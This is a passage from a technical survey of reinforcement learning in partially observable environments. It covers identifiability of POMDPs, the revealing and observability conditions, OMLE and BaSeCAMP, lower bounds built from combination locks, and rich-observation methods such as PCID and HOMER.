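### Two worlds with the same observations

Could a better algorithm separate states within a group? Shaw and colleagues show that none can do so in general, by building two POMDPs with different transitions and the same observations. They start from Sense-Float-Reset with three states and no rewards, so that states 2 and 3 always look alike, and change "float" so that it can also jump between the two ends. Then they apply a similarity transform P with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.95, 0.05). The new transition matrix for "float" is P·T·P⁻¹:

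| Floating from | Original: to states 1, 2, 3 | Transformed: to states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.400, 0.074, 0.526 |
| State 2 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.474, 0.526 |
| State 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.475, 0.399, 0.126 |

All the new entries are valid probabilities. The transform swaps states 2 and 3 and blends them slightly. Exchanging the names of states 2 and 3 in the new model undoes the swap and gives the rows (0.4, 0.526, 0.074), (0.475, 0.126, 0.399) and (0, 0.526, 0.474). These are close to the original rows but not equal to them, so the two models differ by more than a relabelling.

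The rest of the POMDP does not change, except that the starting distribution b becomes b·P⁻¹. P affects only states 2 and 3, which have equal observation probabilities, so P·O_ao·P⁻¹ equals O_ao. The transition matrices for "sense" and "reset" also stay the same, because "sense" leaves the state alone and "reset" sends every state to state 1. In the probability of a sequence of observations, each P⁻¹ cancels with the P of the next step, as in the spectral algorithm, and the last P⁻¹ drops out because the rows of P sum to one, so both models give the same probability. Under random exploration, the long-run distribution is (0.690, 0.208, 0.102) in the original model and (0.690, 0.091, 0.219) in the transformed model, which is also valid.

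A direct check confirms this. After a reset and one, two or three floats, "sense" shows 1 with probability 0.4, 0.41 and 0.314 in both worlds. An agent could experiment forever without finding out which world it is in. If a user asks it to reach state 3, it cannot learn from its data how often floating from state 1 leads there. A reward given only in state 2 would resolve the ambiguity, because the two states would no longer look alike.

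The example depends on the changed "float". In the original problem, floating from state 1 never reaches state 3, and the same P would produce a transition probability of −0.026. So two states with the same observation probabilities do not always make a model ambiguous. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave a general condition under which a model is ambiguous, for POMDPs in which the observation depends only on the state. If two states have the same observation probabilities, every transition has positive probability, and observations over several steps separate all mixtures of hidden states, then a second POMDP exists that produces the same distribution of observations and is not a relabelling of the first. Their proof blends the two states by an amount small enough to keep every probability positive. Because the data have the same distribution under both POMDPs, any estimator must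 have an expected error of at least half the distance between the two POMDPs on at least one of them, however long the record is.

### When good predictions imply the right model

Expectation-maximisation can produce a model that gives the data fairly high probability but has the wrong transition probabilities. Zhang and colleagues studied how wrong a model's parameters can be when its likelihood is nearly as high as the true model's. Their result applies whichever algorithm produced the model.

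The theorem for POMDPs with at least as many observations as states makes four assumptions. The observation matrix has full column rank, with its smallest singular value above some fixed bound. Every action's transition matrix is invertible, with a similar bound. The agent chooses its action from the current observation and gives every action some minimum probability. Finally, it keeps returning to every hidden state, without a fixed cycle. Let n be the length of the record, and let G be the most by which the candidate's log-likelihood falls short of the true model's. Once n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is one relabelling of the hidden states under which

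total error in O ≤ C_O · √(H/n)

total error in T_a ≤ C_T · √(H/n), for every action a

H = G + 2d·log(2·|Ω|·n) + 2·log(4/δ) + 2

Here |Ω| is the number of possible observations and d is the number of free parameters in the model. The constants C_O and C_T grow polynomially as the singular values, the rarest action's probability or the rarest state's frequency shrinks.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot whose drivetrain is healthy, degraded or critical. The robot has three actions (running slowly, running fast and going in for service) and four kinds of sensor reading, so d is 29. For the model with the highest likelihood, G is at most zero. At 95 percent confidence, √(H/n) is about 0.031 after a million steps and 0.0035 after a hundred million. If a candidate predicts worse than the true model by a fixed amount per step, its G grows in proportion to n, so its bound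 never shrinks to zero.

The proof uses the three views again. A small gap in likelihood means that, at most steps, the candidate and the true model give nearly the same probabilities for the next two observations. For each action, these predictions form a three-way table, with one dimension for the steps at which the agent took the action and one for each of the two observations. Each hidden state contributes a product of three lists to this table: the model's belief in that state at each step, the state's observation probabilities, and the probabilities of the observation after the action. A quantitative version of Kruskal's theorem shows that two tables that nearly agree have nearly the same lists, up to relabelling the hidden states. The observation probabilities do not depend on the action, so the same relabelling works for all actions.

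This supports the usual practice of running expectation-maximisation from many starting points and keeping the most probable model, because under the assumptions a model with badly wrong parameters must fit a long record noticeably worse than the true one. But the theorem does not help to find a model close to the true one. It also does not cover the problems on which Shaw and colleagues saw the method fail. In Sense-Float-Reset, several states look alike. In Tiger, the agent hears the tiger only when it listens, whereas the theorem assumes that observations depend on the state alone.

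Tiger's doors are less of an obstacle for Zhang and colleagues than for Azizzadenesheli and colleagues because an appendix replaces the condition on each action with a condition on the transition matrices placed side by side, which a single well-conditioned invertible action is enough to satisfy. A service that always restored the warehouse robot to health would fail the original condition, for the same reason as opening a door, but would pass the relaxed one if running the robot slowly wears it down in a way that keeps its three health states distinguishable.

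When there are more hidden states than observations, the observation matrix cannot have full column rank. In this case, Zhang and colleagues require some sequence of actions whose combined observations separate all mixtures of hidden states, and an agent that performs such sequences regularly. They also keep the requirement of invertible transitions and require any two states to differ in their immediate observations. They show that these conditions are not enough by constructing two POMDPs that meet them all but have different transitions and almost indistinguishable observations. Half of the states can be identified from their observations, and the other half emit coin flips with slightly different biases. Apart from some very rare transitions, the two POMDPs produce the same distribution of records until the agent sees nearly as many consecutive coin flips as there are coin states, and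 the probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length. With 200 states, their lower bound on the length of the record is about 170 million observations.

In this example, future observations separate the hidden states, but past observations hardly ever do. The agent's beliefs keep returning to nearly the same mixture of the coin states, so it cannot work out what each coin state does. Zhang and colleagues add the condition that pasts of moderate length must also separate every mixture of states. A polynomial amount of data is then enough, and they describe the result as the first finite-sample guarantee for recovering all the parameters of POMDPs with more states than observations.

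The user can also narrow the search to models with a known structure, such as the physics of heat flow in a building, and the guarantee still holds if the true model is among them. A later section covers language models that propose such structures. The recovered states still have no names, so an operator who wants to penalise the warehouse robot's "critical" state has to work out which recovered state that is, for example from its typical vibration readings.

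The constants and the required length of the record depend on how the agent behaves while it collects data. If it rarely tries an informative sequence of actions, or rarely reaches some state, it can need many times more data. But which sequences are informative depends on the transition and observation probabilities, which the agent does not yet know, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how to choose a good rule for collecting data.

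## Exploring efficiently when the state is hidden (2016 to 2026)

Random actions may not produce the data that Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires, because some states can be reached only through a long sequence of correct actions. An agent that starts without a model has to choose what to try next based on what it has observed so far.

### The combination lock

A combination lock, like the one in the section on learning by experiment, shows how hard exploration can be when the state is hidden. The agent presses one of four buttons at each of ten steps. The hidden state is "good" as long as every press so far has been right, and the first wrong press turns it to "bad" for the rest of the episode. The two states look the same until the end, when the agent receives a reward of 1 if the state is still good and 0 otherwise.

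There are 4¹⁰ (about a million) sequences, and a failed episode rules out only one, so the agent has to try half of them to have an even chance of opening the lock. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) uses a lock of this kind to prove the exponential lower bound mentioned in the first section.

The lock is hard even though it has only two hidden states. If the agent could see the state, it would need at most 31 episodes, because each failure would reveal the first wrong press and each of the ten steps has only three wrong buttons.

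Even a poor view of the state helps a great deal. Suppose a lamp shows the state after every press and is right 85 percent of the time. The agent can try each button 15 times as its first press, keep the one after which the lamp mostly shows "good", and repeat this for each later press. This takes 600 episodes and finds the combination with a probability above 97 percent. If the lamp is right 55 percent of the time, the agent needs about 1,000 trials per button at each press, or 40,000 episodes. A lamp that is right half the time gives no information, so the agent must again search a million sequences.

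### Observations that reveal the state

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) gives a general condition on how much observations must reveal about the hidden state. The observation probabilities form a matrix with one column per hidden state and one row per observation. If there are S hidden states, the *revealing condition* requires the Sth largest singular value of this matrix to be at least some positive number α.

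For listening in the Tiger problem, the observation matrix is [0.85, 0.15; 0.15, 0.85], and its singular values are 1 and 0.7. The smaller one measures how much of a difference between two beliefs shows up in the observation probabilities. If the probability that the tiger is on the left rises by 0.1, the probability of hearing "left" rises by 0.07. The smaller singular value falls to 0.1 when listening is 55 percent reliable, and to 0 when it is 50 percent reliable.

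It is not enough for every pair of states to look different. In the noisier hallway of the previous section, the three positions give "end-left" with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The middle therefore looks the same as an even mixture of the two ends, and the third singular value of the observation matrix is 0. Liu and colleagues show that this matrix has rank S exactly when any two mixtures of states with no state in common give different observation probabilities. If two such mixtures look the same, they can be used to build a lock.

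Unlike the assumptions of the 2016 spectral methods, the condition does not restrict transitions, so the agent may have to search for some states. Jin and colleagues described their algorithm as the first provably efficient one for strategic exploration under partial observability.

### Optimistic maximum likelihood estimation

Two years later, Liu and colleagues gave a simpler algorithm, *optimistic maximum likelihood estimation* (OMLE). The user supplies the number of hidden states, α and the reward for each observation. The algorithm maintains a *confidence set* of all models that remain plausible given the data.

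1. Start with every POMDP of the right size that satisfies the revealing condition.
2. Find the model in the set whose best policy has the highest expected reward, and follow that policy for one episode.
3. Add the policy and the resulting actions and observations to the data.
4. Compute the log-likelihood of all the data under every model. Keep the models that come within a margin β of the highest value, and return to step 2.

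Liu and colleagues choose the margin β so that the true model stays in the set with high probability. This margin is roughly proportional to the number of free probabilities in the model and grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

If the agent facing the lock with the 85-percent lamp knows everything except the combination, each combination is a model in which entering it earns a reward of 1. The agent enters one of them. If its first press is wrong, the lamp usually shows "bad" right away. After several such episodes, the agent can drop from the set all 262,144 combinations that begin with that press. Without the lamp, each failure would remove only one combination.

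The general proof has three parts. The first uses optimism. While the true model is in the set, the most optimistic model promises at least V_best, the highest value that any policy reaches in the real environment. The shortfall of the chosen policy π is therefore limited by the model's own error about π:

V_best − V(π) ≤ V_model(π) − V(π)

So either the policy is nearly optimal, or the model is wrong about what happens when the agent follows it, in which case following it produces evidence against the model.

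The second part shows that a surviving model, one whose likelihood on the data is close to the highest, must predict the outcomes of the earlier policies nearly as well as the true model does. Liu and colleagues bound the sum of its squared errors on those policies by a multiple of β.

The third part deals with policies the agent has not tried. It writes each model's predictions as products of matrices, as in the spectral algorithm. The error in each matrix matters only through the state vectors that the matrix multiplies, and these vectors span at most S dimensions. A new policy can therefore expose a large error only if it leads to state vectors that the earlier policies did not cover, which can happen only a limited number of times in S dimensions. The errors also gain a factor of 1/α because the matrices contain the pseudo-inverse of the observation matrix.

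Liu and colleagues bound the regret over K episodes by √K times a polynomial in 1/α and the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps per episode. The bound on the average shortfall per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples, and the number of episodes needed to find a policy within ε of the best grows at most in proportion to 1/ε². The algorithm of Jin and colleagues gives a weaker regret bound, which grows as K^(2/3).

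These guarantees assume that the environment resets before every episode. Zhang and colleagues report that Russo and colleagues achieved regret proportional to the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors, without resets. They did so first with known observation probabilities (2025) and then with unknown ones (2026). Both results require at least as many possible observations as hidden states.

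### A good policy without the right model

OMLE finds a good policy, sometimes without recovering the model. Suppose an environment has two hidden states and draws a new one with equal probability at every step, whatever the agent does. The agent observes "left" with probability 0.85 in one state and 0.15 in the other. A model that uses 0.6 and 0.4 instead gives every sequence of observations the same probability. Both models satisfy the revealing condition, with values of 0.7 and 0.2, so no amount of data will remove the wrong one from OMLE's confidence set. The agent loses nothing by using the wrong model, since its rewards depend on the observations. The parameter-recovery theorem of Zhang and colleagues rules out this case by also requiring some invertible transitions.

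The model may also be wrong about states the agent can hardly ever reach. Such errors have little effect on any policy's reward, so the proof does not need to bound them.

*Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) extended the algorithm to predictive state representations. Learning these is intractable in general, so the guarantee covers a "well-conditioned" subclass, which includes the revealing POMDPs. The observations may be continuous, such as sensor readings with Gaussian noise. Under a slightly stronger condition, a variant explores without rewards and returns an approximate model of the dynamics, from which a planner can compute a near-optimal policy for any reward function.

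### Looking several steps ahead

When there are more hidden states than observations, the Sth singular value of the observation matrix is always 0. Liu and colleagues replace the single observation with the next m observations. Their matrix has one column per hidden state and one row for every combination of m − 1 actions and m observations. Each entry is the probability of those observations if the agent starts in that state and takes those actions. The *m-step revealing condition* requires the Sth singular value of this matrix to be at least α.

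The Tiger problem needs this version because, after a door opens and the tiger moves, the agent's observation does not depend on the tiger's new position until the agent acts again. Two observations with a listen between them distinguish the tiger's two possible positions, and the matrix for listening again has a smallest singular value of 0.7.

The one change OMLE needs is that in each round the agent follows the optimistic policy for the first h steps and then acts at random, repeating this for every h up to H − m, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The random actions are necessary because there may be only one sequence of m − 1 actions that distinguishes the states, and the optimistic policy may never take it. With A actions, a random sequence matches it with probability 1/A^(m−1), which is 1 in 256 for four actions and m = 5. The number of episodes in the guarantee is polynomial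 in A^m.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for some m-step revealing POMDPs, any algorithm needs on the order of A^(m−1) episodes. Their construction resembles the combination lock without a lamp. That lock satisfies the revealing condition with m = 11 and α = 1, because entering the correct combination from the first step shows whether the starting state was good or bad, but finding that combination is the whole learning problem.

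### How much data any algorithm needs

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, compared the best known algorithms with lower bounds that no algorithm can beat. In the table, S, A, Z and T are the numbers of hidden states, actions, possible observations and episodes. The bounds omit constants, logarithms and the episode length. They apply when Z is at least on the order of S·A and trying every sequence of actions would be less efficient.

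| Quantity | Unavoidable | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes for an ε-optimal policy, one-step condition | S·√Z·A / (α²ε²) | S²·Z·A / (α²ε²) |
| Episodes for an ε-optimal policy, m-step condition | (S^1.5 + S·A)·√Z·A^(m−1) / (α²ε²) | S²·Z·A^m / (α²ε²) |
| Regret, one-step condition | √(S·√Z·A·T) / α | S·Z·√(A·T) / α |
| Regret, m-step condition | (S·√Z·A^m/α²)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | (S²·Z·A^m/α²)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |

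The dependence on α and ε is therefore settled. Halving either one quadruples the data needed. For ten states and a hundred observations, the two bounds in the first row differ by a factor of 100. When the agent can see the state, the data needed grows in proportion to S, so the factor of S^1.5 in the second row is due to partial observability.

In the hard environment behind these bounds, the agent first walks through a tree whose states it can see. If it takes a particular action at a particular leaf and step, all unknown to it, it enters the good state of a lock with probability ε. Otherwise it enters the bad state. The two states look alike, but the agent knows a test action that ends the episode without reward and shows it one symbol. The symbol is drawn uniformly from the possible observations in the bad state, and from a slightly uneven distribution in the good state.

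To check one entrance to the lock, the agent must either guess the combination or collect enough symbols to notice the unevenness. Noticing the unevenness is known to take a number of samples proportional to √Z. There are on the order of S·A·H entrances to check, which gives the bound in the first row, apart from small differences in the full construction.

The size of Z matters most when the observations are images. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses locks in which every state can produce exponentially many observations. Each observation belongs to only one state, but the learner nearly always sees a new one, so it cannot tell when it has left the right path.

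In the last row of the table, T^(2/3) replaces √T because the test button and the rewarding buttons are different. An agent that spends N episodes on tests gives up about N in reward. Its estimates are off by about 1/√N, so the remaining episodes lose about T/√N in total. The total loss is smallest when N is about T^(2/3). After a million episodes, the regret is roughly 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. Under the one-step condition, the agent learns about the state whatever it does, so it does not have to choose between information and reward. Chen and colleagues suggest that √T might be possible if every sequence of actions revealed something about the state, but they leave the question open.

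### Planning when the model is known

All these bounds count episodes, not computation. Step 2 of OMLE searches over every model in the set and every policy. Liu and colleagues estimate that a plain search takes time exponential in H·S²·A + H·S·Z, a quantity that equals 200 even for the ten-step lock with a lamp.

Planning is a harder obstacle in the search, because it is PSPACE-hard even with a single known model. Later proofs extended this hardness result to finding a value within a constant error of the best. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) noticed that hard instances from the original 1987 work give the agent no observations about the hidden state, and asked whether informative observations make planning easier.

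Their condition, *observability*, resembles the revealing condition. For two beliefs b and b′ over the hidden states, let ‖b − b′‖ be the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, and let Ob and Ob′ be the observation probabilities that they imply. The environment is γ-observable if, for every pair of beliefs,

‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ γ·‖b − b′‖

Listening in the Tiger problem has γ = 0.7. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 0.5, regardless of the number of states. Liu and colleagues prove that γ lies between α/√S and 4α√Z, so the two conditions are equivalent up to factors of order √S and √Z.

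Under observability, the effect of the initial belief fades as observations accumulate. Suppose two agents initially give the tiger probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 of being on the left. Once they have heard it on the left two more times than on the right, their beliefs are 0.97 and 0.78. When the difference is four, they are 0.999 and 0.991. Golowich and colleagues prove that the effect fades in every γ-observable POMDP, whatever its transitions and whatever the policy. If one agent starts from the correct belief and the other from equal probabilities, the expected distance between their beliefs after t steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)^t · S.

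An agent can therefore discard everything but the last L actions and observations, start from equal probabilities L steps ago, and still have nearly the right belief. The planner treats each possible window of L steps as a state of an ordinary MDP, which standard methods solve. The necessary L grows only with the logarithm of S·H/ε, and the total running time is

H · (Z·A)^(C·log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

where C is a constant. Such a time is *quasi-polynomial*: the exponent is not fixed, as it would be in a polynomial, but grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a size n of 1,000, n³ is 10⁹, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰ and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

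The result matters more for theory than for practice. With two states and γ = 0.7, the bound guarantees an expected distance below 0.01 only after 20 steps. With three actions and two observations, there are 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible windows of that length.

Golowich and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. Under this conjecture, no planner for γ-observable POMDPs can run in time (SAHZ)^(o(log(SAHZ/ε)/γ)), where o(·) stands for anything that grows more slowly than the expression in the brackets. They also show that, under the same conjecture, planning takes exponential time if only pairs of states, and not all mixtures of states, look different.

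Practitioners have long fed short windows of history to ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, prove guarantees for a standard method of this type, which alternates between estimating the value of its policy and improving the policy. The error from cutting off the history shrinks exponentially with the length of the window. They assume that every action and observation brings any two beliefs closer by a fixed factor. The Tiger problem violates this assumption, because an agent certain that the tiger is on the left and another certain that it is on the right will never agree, however long they listen. Golowich and colleagues require convergence only on average, and only from a starting belief that rules nothing out.

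### A condition that a computer can check

Observability requires at least as many observations as states, and Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, prove that computing the best γ for a given environment is NP-hard. They propose a weaker condition, calling an environment *ρ-decodable* if some rule for guessing the state from the current observation is right with probability at least ρ in every state. Guessing that the tiger is on the side it is heard from gives ρ = 0.85. A linear programme finds the best rule and its ρ in polynomial time.

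Every observable environment is decodable, with ρ at least a constant times γ², but so are many environments that are not observable. For example, if every corridor in a building looks like exactly one other, guessing between the two gives ρ = 0.5, even though there are half as many observations as states.

The planner of Dobson and colleagues treats the agent as making such a guess at every step. With ρ = 0.5, the chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is below one in a thousand. If the time of the last correct guess were known, the planner could compute the exact belief from that step on. Since it is unknown, the planner maintains, for each of the last L steps, the probability that the last correct guess came at that step. The running time is quasi-polynomial for every fixed ρ. The argument does not require the belief to forget its start, so the current belief may depend on the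 whole history.

Decodability makes planning easier, but not learning. Any environment with two hidden states is at least 0.5-decodable, because a random guess between them is right half the time. The lock without a lamp is therefore easy to plan in once the agent knows the combination, but learning the combination still takes about a million episodes.

### Learning without an intractable step

A learner does not have the model that these planners need, and the main obstacle to learning it is again exploration. To estimate how one window of history leads to the next, the agent must visit every hidden state that any policy can reach, but it cannot see which states it has visited.

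Seeing every possible observation does not guarantee that an agent has visited every hidden state. Suppose one room shows mostly red and a little blue, another shows mostly green and a little blue, and a third shows red, green and blue equally often. An agent can see all three colours many times without entering the third room.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, solved this with a *barycentric spanner*. This is a small set of policies, one per possible observation, chosen so that any other policy's distribution of observations at a given step is a weighted sum of theirs, with weights between −2 and 2. Under observability, the same weights apply to the distributions over hidden states. If some policy reaches the third room often, at least one policy in the spanner must also reach it fairly often, because a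 few small probabilities with weights this small cannot add up to a large one.

Their algorithm, BaSeCAMP, works as follows:

1. Follow the current exploring policies, then act at random for the length of a window, and estimate from the results how windows follow one another. This gives an ordinary MDP.
2. Compute a spanner in this estimated MDP for every step of the episode.
3. Mix the spanner's policies into the exploring policies and repeat.
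4. After enough rounds, compute the best policy in each estimated MDP, try them all in the real environment, and keep the one with the highest average reward.

The repetition is necessary because early estimates contain errors, and a spanner computed from them can miss states that are hard to reach. Golowich and colleagues prove that in each round the agent either explores well enough or begins to visit a pair of state and step that it had neglected. There are only S·H pairs in total, so the number of rounds is limited.

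BaSeCAMP was the first learning algorithm for POMDPs that works under reasonable assumptions without using an intractable subroutine. Its running time and the number of episodes it needs are both quasi-polynomial. OMLE needs only polynomially many episodes but far more computation. Golowich and colleagues thought it plausible that one algorithm could combine quasi-polynomial time with polynomially many episodes, but left the question open.

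### Extra information about the state

Sometimes a learner can observe the same hidden state more than once, as when a player reloads a saved game and looks around again. *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that, after each episode ends, receives k − 1 additional observations from every hidden state it passed through. The learner can use them to improve its model, but not to choose its actions during that episode.

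In the noisier hallway, one observation cannot distinguish the middle from an even mixture of the two ends, but two observations of the same position can. The probability of seeing "end-left" both times is 0.25 in the middle and 0.34 for the mixture (the average of 0.64 and 0.04). The two-observation matrix has rank 3, and a version of OMLE that uses all k observations in the likelihood needs only polynomially many samples.

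Guo and colleagues prove that for large enough k this works whenever the observation distributions of every two states differ by at least some minimum amount. They also give a more direct method for such environments, which compares the batches of observations from different visits to decide which visits were to the same state, and so reconstructs the states up to relabelling. Extra observations don't help with the lock without a lamp, because its two states always look the same.

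Showing the learner the hidden states after each episode helps it more. Guo and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues proved polynomial sample complexity in this setting for any POMDP with finitely many states, without a condition on the observations. The lock then takes 31 episodes, the same as when its state is fully visible. The final policy still has to act on observations alone, so planning remains difficult.

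In a simulator, a designer can give a learner the hidden state throughout training, but not afterwards. Researchers call this *privileged information*, and *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) studies it. One appealing use is to train an expert that sees the state, then train a student to copy the expert from observations alone.

The Tiger problem shows how this can fail. The expert sees where the tiger is, opens the other door at once and earns 10. It never listens, so the student has no example of listening to copy. To the student, the expert appears to open each door half the time, and a student that copies this behavior loses 45 on average. The listening policy from the first section earns about 4 on average, after subtracting the penalty for listening.

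### Learning from someone else's records

An agent may also have to learn from data that another policy collected. In *off-policy evaluation*, for instance, a hospital might use records of its doctors' past treatments to estimate how a new treatment rule would perform. According to *Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Zhang and Jiang showed in 2025 that polynomially many records suffice under a multi-step revealing condition, provided that the policy that collected the records has no memory. Zhang and Jiang conjectured that the task is intractable when that policy depends on the history, and Luo and colleagues proved this in October 2026.

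In this construction, the agent's first action sets a hidden bit. Each later action either preserves the bit or resets it to a fresh random value. At the end the agent sees the bit and receives it as its reward. There are two possible environments. If the first action is a preserving one, the bit starts as 1 with an average probability of 1/4 in the first environment and 3/4 in the second. The policy under evaluation always preserves, so its value is 1/4 or 3/4.

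The logging policy preserves the bit with probability 1/4 at each step and resets it otherwise. After a reset, the two environments behave identically, so only an episode without a reset shows which one produced the data. An 11-step episode has ten chances to reset, so only about one in a million (1 in 4¹⁰) has no resets. Luo and colleagues prove that with up to about 200,000 logged episodes of this length, every estimator is off by more than 1/8 with probability at least 3/8 in one of the two environments. An agent that chose its own actions could preserve the bit every time and tell the environments apart with 98 percent confidence after 15 episodes.

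This example meets all the usual conditions. The logging policy takes every action with probability at least 1/8, its histories cover all the hidden states, and future observations reveal the current state. They reveal it because the policy's choice between two kinds of reset depends on its earlier actions, which are correlated with the bit. The observation after a reset therefore contains a hint about the bit that the reset has just erased. The hint separates the hidden states within each environment, but it has the same distribution in both, so it gives no information about which environment produced the data.

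Luo and colleagues also give conditions under which evaluation is possible. One remedy is to record the bit with a sensor before a reset can erase it. If the sensor has an unknown bias, early readings alone still require exponentially many records, because they cannot separate the bias from the starting probability of the bit. Readings taken after a reset, when the distribution of the bit is known, calibrate the sensor. If fixed fractions of the episodes include each kind of reading, the number of records needed no longer depends on episode length.

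## Recovering states from images and other rich observations (2016 to 2026)

A single camera image can contain everything an agent needs to know about the present state. For example, a robot can see from one image whether it is in a kitchen or a library, provided it can tell pictures of the two apart. At first it lacks a *decoder*, a rule that turns an observation into a state.

An agent with a correct decoder always knows the current state and can forget its history, unlike an agent in the earlier sections, where the state is truly hidden. In the Tiger problem, for example, even an agent that knows the environment perfectly is unsure where the tiger is and has to weigh its whole history.

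The methods in this section fail when two states can produce the same image. A decoder would give two identical-looking corridors the same label, and what happens next would then depend on how the robot got there as well as on the label. A designer can sometimes fix this by treating several recent frames as one observation. For example, two frames of a swinging pole show its speed, which a single frame does not. In the float problem from the section on predictive states, however, no fixed number of steps is enough.

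### Block Markov decision processes

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues named the formal model the *block Markov decision process* in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019). The model has a small number of hidden states and a possibly infinite set of observations. Each observation can occur in only one state, so the observations fall into separate blocks, one per state.

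Block MDPs satisfy the revealing condition of the previous section as fully as any environment could. But the data required by the guarantees in that section grow with the number of possible observations, and a camera may never produce the same image twice. Du and colleagues instead give the learner a set of candidate functions, such as neural networks of a certain size, and assume that one of them separates the blocks correctly. The data needed then grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles the logarithm. *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* (2022) covers learners that have no such set and must learn from data collected by a fixed policy.

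The learner isn't told which state each image shows, but it can train on labels taken from its own past. Suppose a robot in a lobby goes left or right with equal probability. Going left leads to the kitchen 90 percent of the time and otherwise to the library, and going right does the reverse. The robot trains a network to estimate, from the next picture, the probability that it went left. The best estimate is 0.9 for every kitchen picture, however different the pictures look, and 0.1 for every library picture. The network's estimates therefore cluster around two values, one for each room.

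The algorithm of Du and colleagues, PCID, applies this one time step after another:

1. Pick at random one of the policies that reach the states of the previous step, follow it, and then take a random action.
2. Train a regression to predict, from the new observation, which previous state and action led to it.
3. Cluster the predictions. Each cluster is a hidden state, and the decoder assigns an observation to the nearest cluster.
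4. Count the transitions between decoded states, and compute for each new state the policy that reaches it most often. Then move on to the next step.

Once the decoder is good, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with a few states (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Du and colleagues prove that the number of episodes PCID needs grows polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps. PCID also needs more episodes when the hardest-to-reach state is harder to reach, and when the states' lists of predictions in step 2 are more alike.

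The experiments tested PCID on combination locks with H steps, three states per step and four buttons, where a random sequence of H presses stays on a good path with probability 1/2^H. Each observation encoded the state in three bits and added H random bits. PCID needed about five times as many episodes as a near-optimal method that was given the hidden state. Standard Q-learning, which was also given the state but explored by occasional random presses, could not solve locks of 15 or more steps within 100,000 episodes.

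Another version of the test broke the block assumption by adding Gaussian noise to the three marks. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, PCID with a linear decoder did about as well as before. At 0.3, it failed to solve a 40-step lock with random transitions within 100,000 episodes. With that much noise, even the best decoder of single observations misreads the state about 1.7 percent of the time, so about half of all 40-step episodes contain at least one mistake. PCID does not keep a belief state, which could correct many of these mistakes.

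### Real and imposter transitions

PCID also fails when two states have the same past. Suppose going left leads to the kitchen or the library with equal probability, and going right leads to the cellar. A picture of either the kitchen or the library shows that the robot went left, so PCID merges the two rooms, even if their doors lead to different places.

Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, observed that merging such rooms does no harm when the aim is to reach them. Any policy that reaches the kitchen twice as often also reaches the library twice as often, so one policy is best for both. Their algorithm, HOMER, works as follows for each time step:

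1. Use the policies already learned for the previous step, followed by a random action, to collect transitions. Each consists of an observation x, an action a and the next observation x′.
2. In about half of them, replace x′ with the next observation from a different transition. These are the *imposters*.
3. Train a classifier to tell real transitions from imposters. It may use x and x′ only after reducing each to one of N codes.
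4. For each code of x′, learn the policy that most often reaches an observation with that code, and add it to the set.

After the last step, the agent uses all these policies to collect data and learns a policy for whatever reward it receives.

Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability of moving to state s′, and ρ(s′) the overall frequency of s′ in the data. The best possible classifier gives a transition the probability T/(T + ρ) of being real. If the robot goes left half the time, the kitchen and the library each have T = 1/2 after "left" and ρ = 1/4, which gives 2/3. The cellar gives 0 after "left" and 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 after "right". The codes must therefore separate the cellar from the other two rooms, but not the kitchen from the library. HOMER's policies can still act differently in the kitchen and the library because they take the raw observation as input, not the code. The classifier's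 code for the earlier observation x depends on what comes next and can separate these two rooms, but the theorem does not cover that code.

Misra and colleagues prove that, with high probability, HOMER learns for each state a policy that reaches it at least half as often as any policy could, and that its final policy is near-optimal. The number of episodes is polynomial and does not depend on the number of possible observations, but it can be very large. For ten states, four actions and ten steps, the polynomial's first term alone exceeds 10¹¹. That term also grows with the cube of 1/η, where η is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the hardest state. In practice HOMER needs far fewer episodes. Misra and colleagues tested it on a lock in which random search finds the best reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and it consistently found a near-optimal policy.

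Some ambiguity remains even here. If a room's lamp is lit in 80 percent of its pictures and dark in the rest, one state with a flickering lamp fits the data as well as two states, one lit and one dark, that have the same exits and that every route reaches in the ratio 80 to 20. Misra and colleagues choose the smaller model by convention, much as Moore merges equivalent states to get a reduced machine.

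### Predicting the action from two observations

An *inverse model* takes two observations and predicts the action the agent took between them. Training an encoder as part of an inverse model encourages it to keep whatever the agent can affect and discard the rest. For example, a television playing in the corner of a robot's view changes thousands of pixels but doesn't help predict whether the robot turned left.

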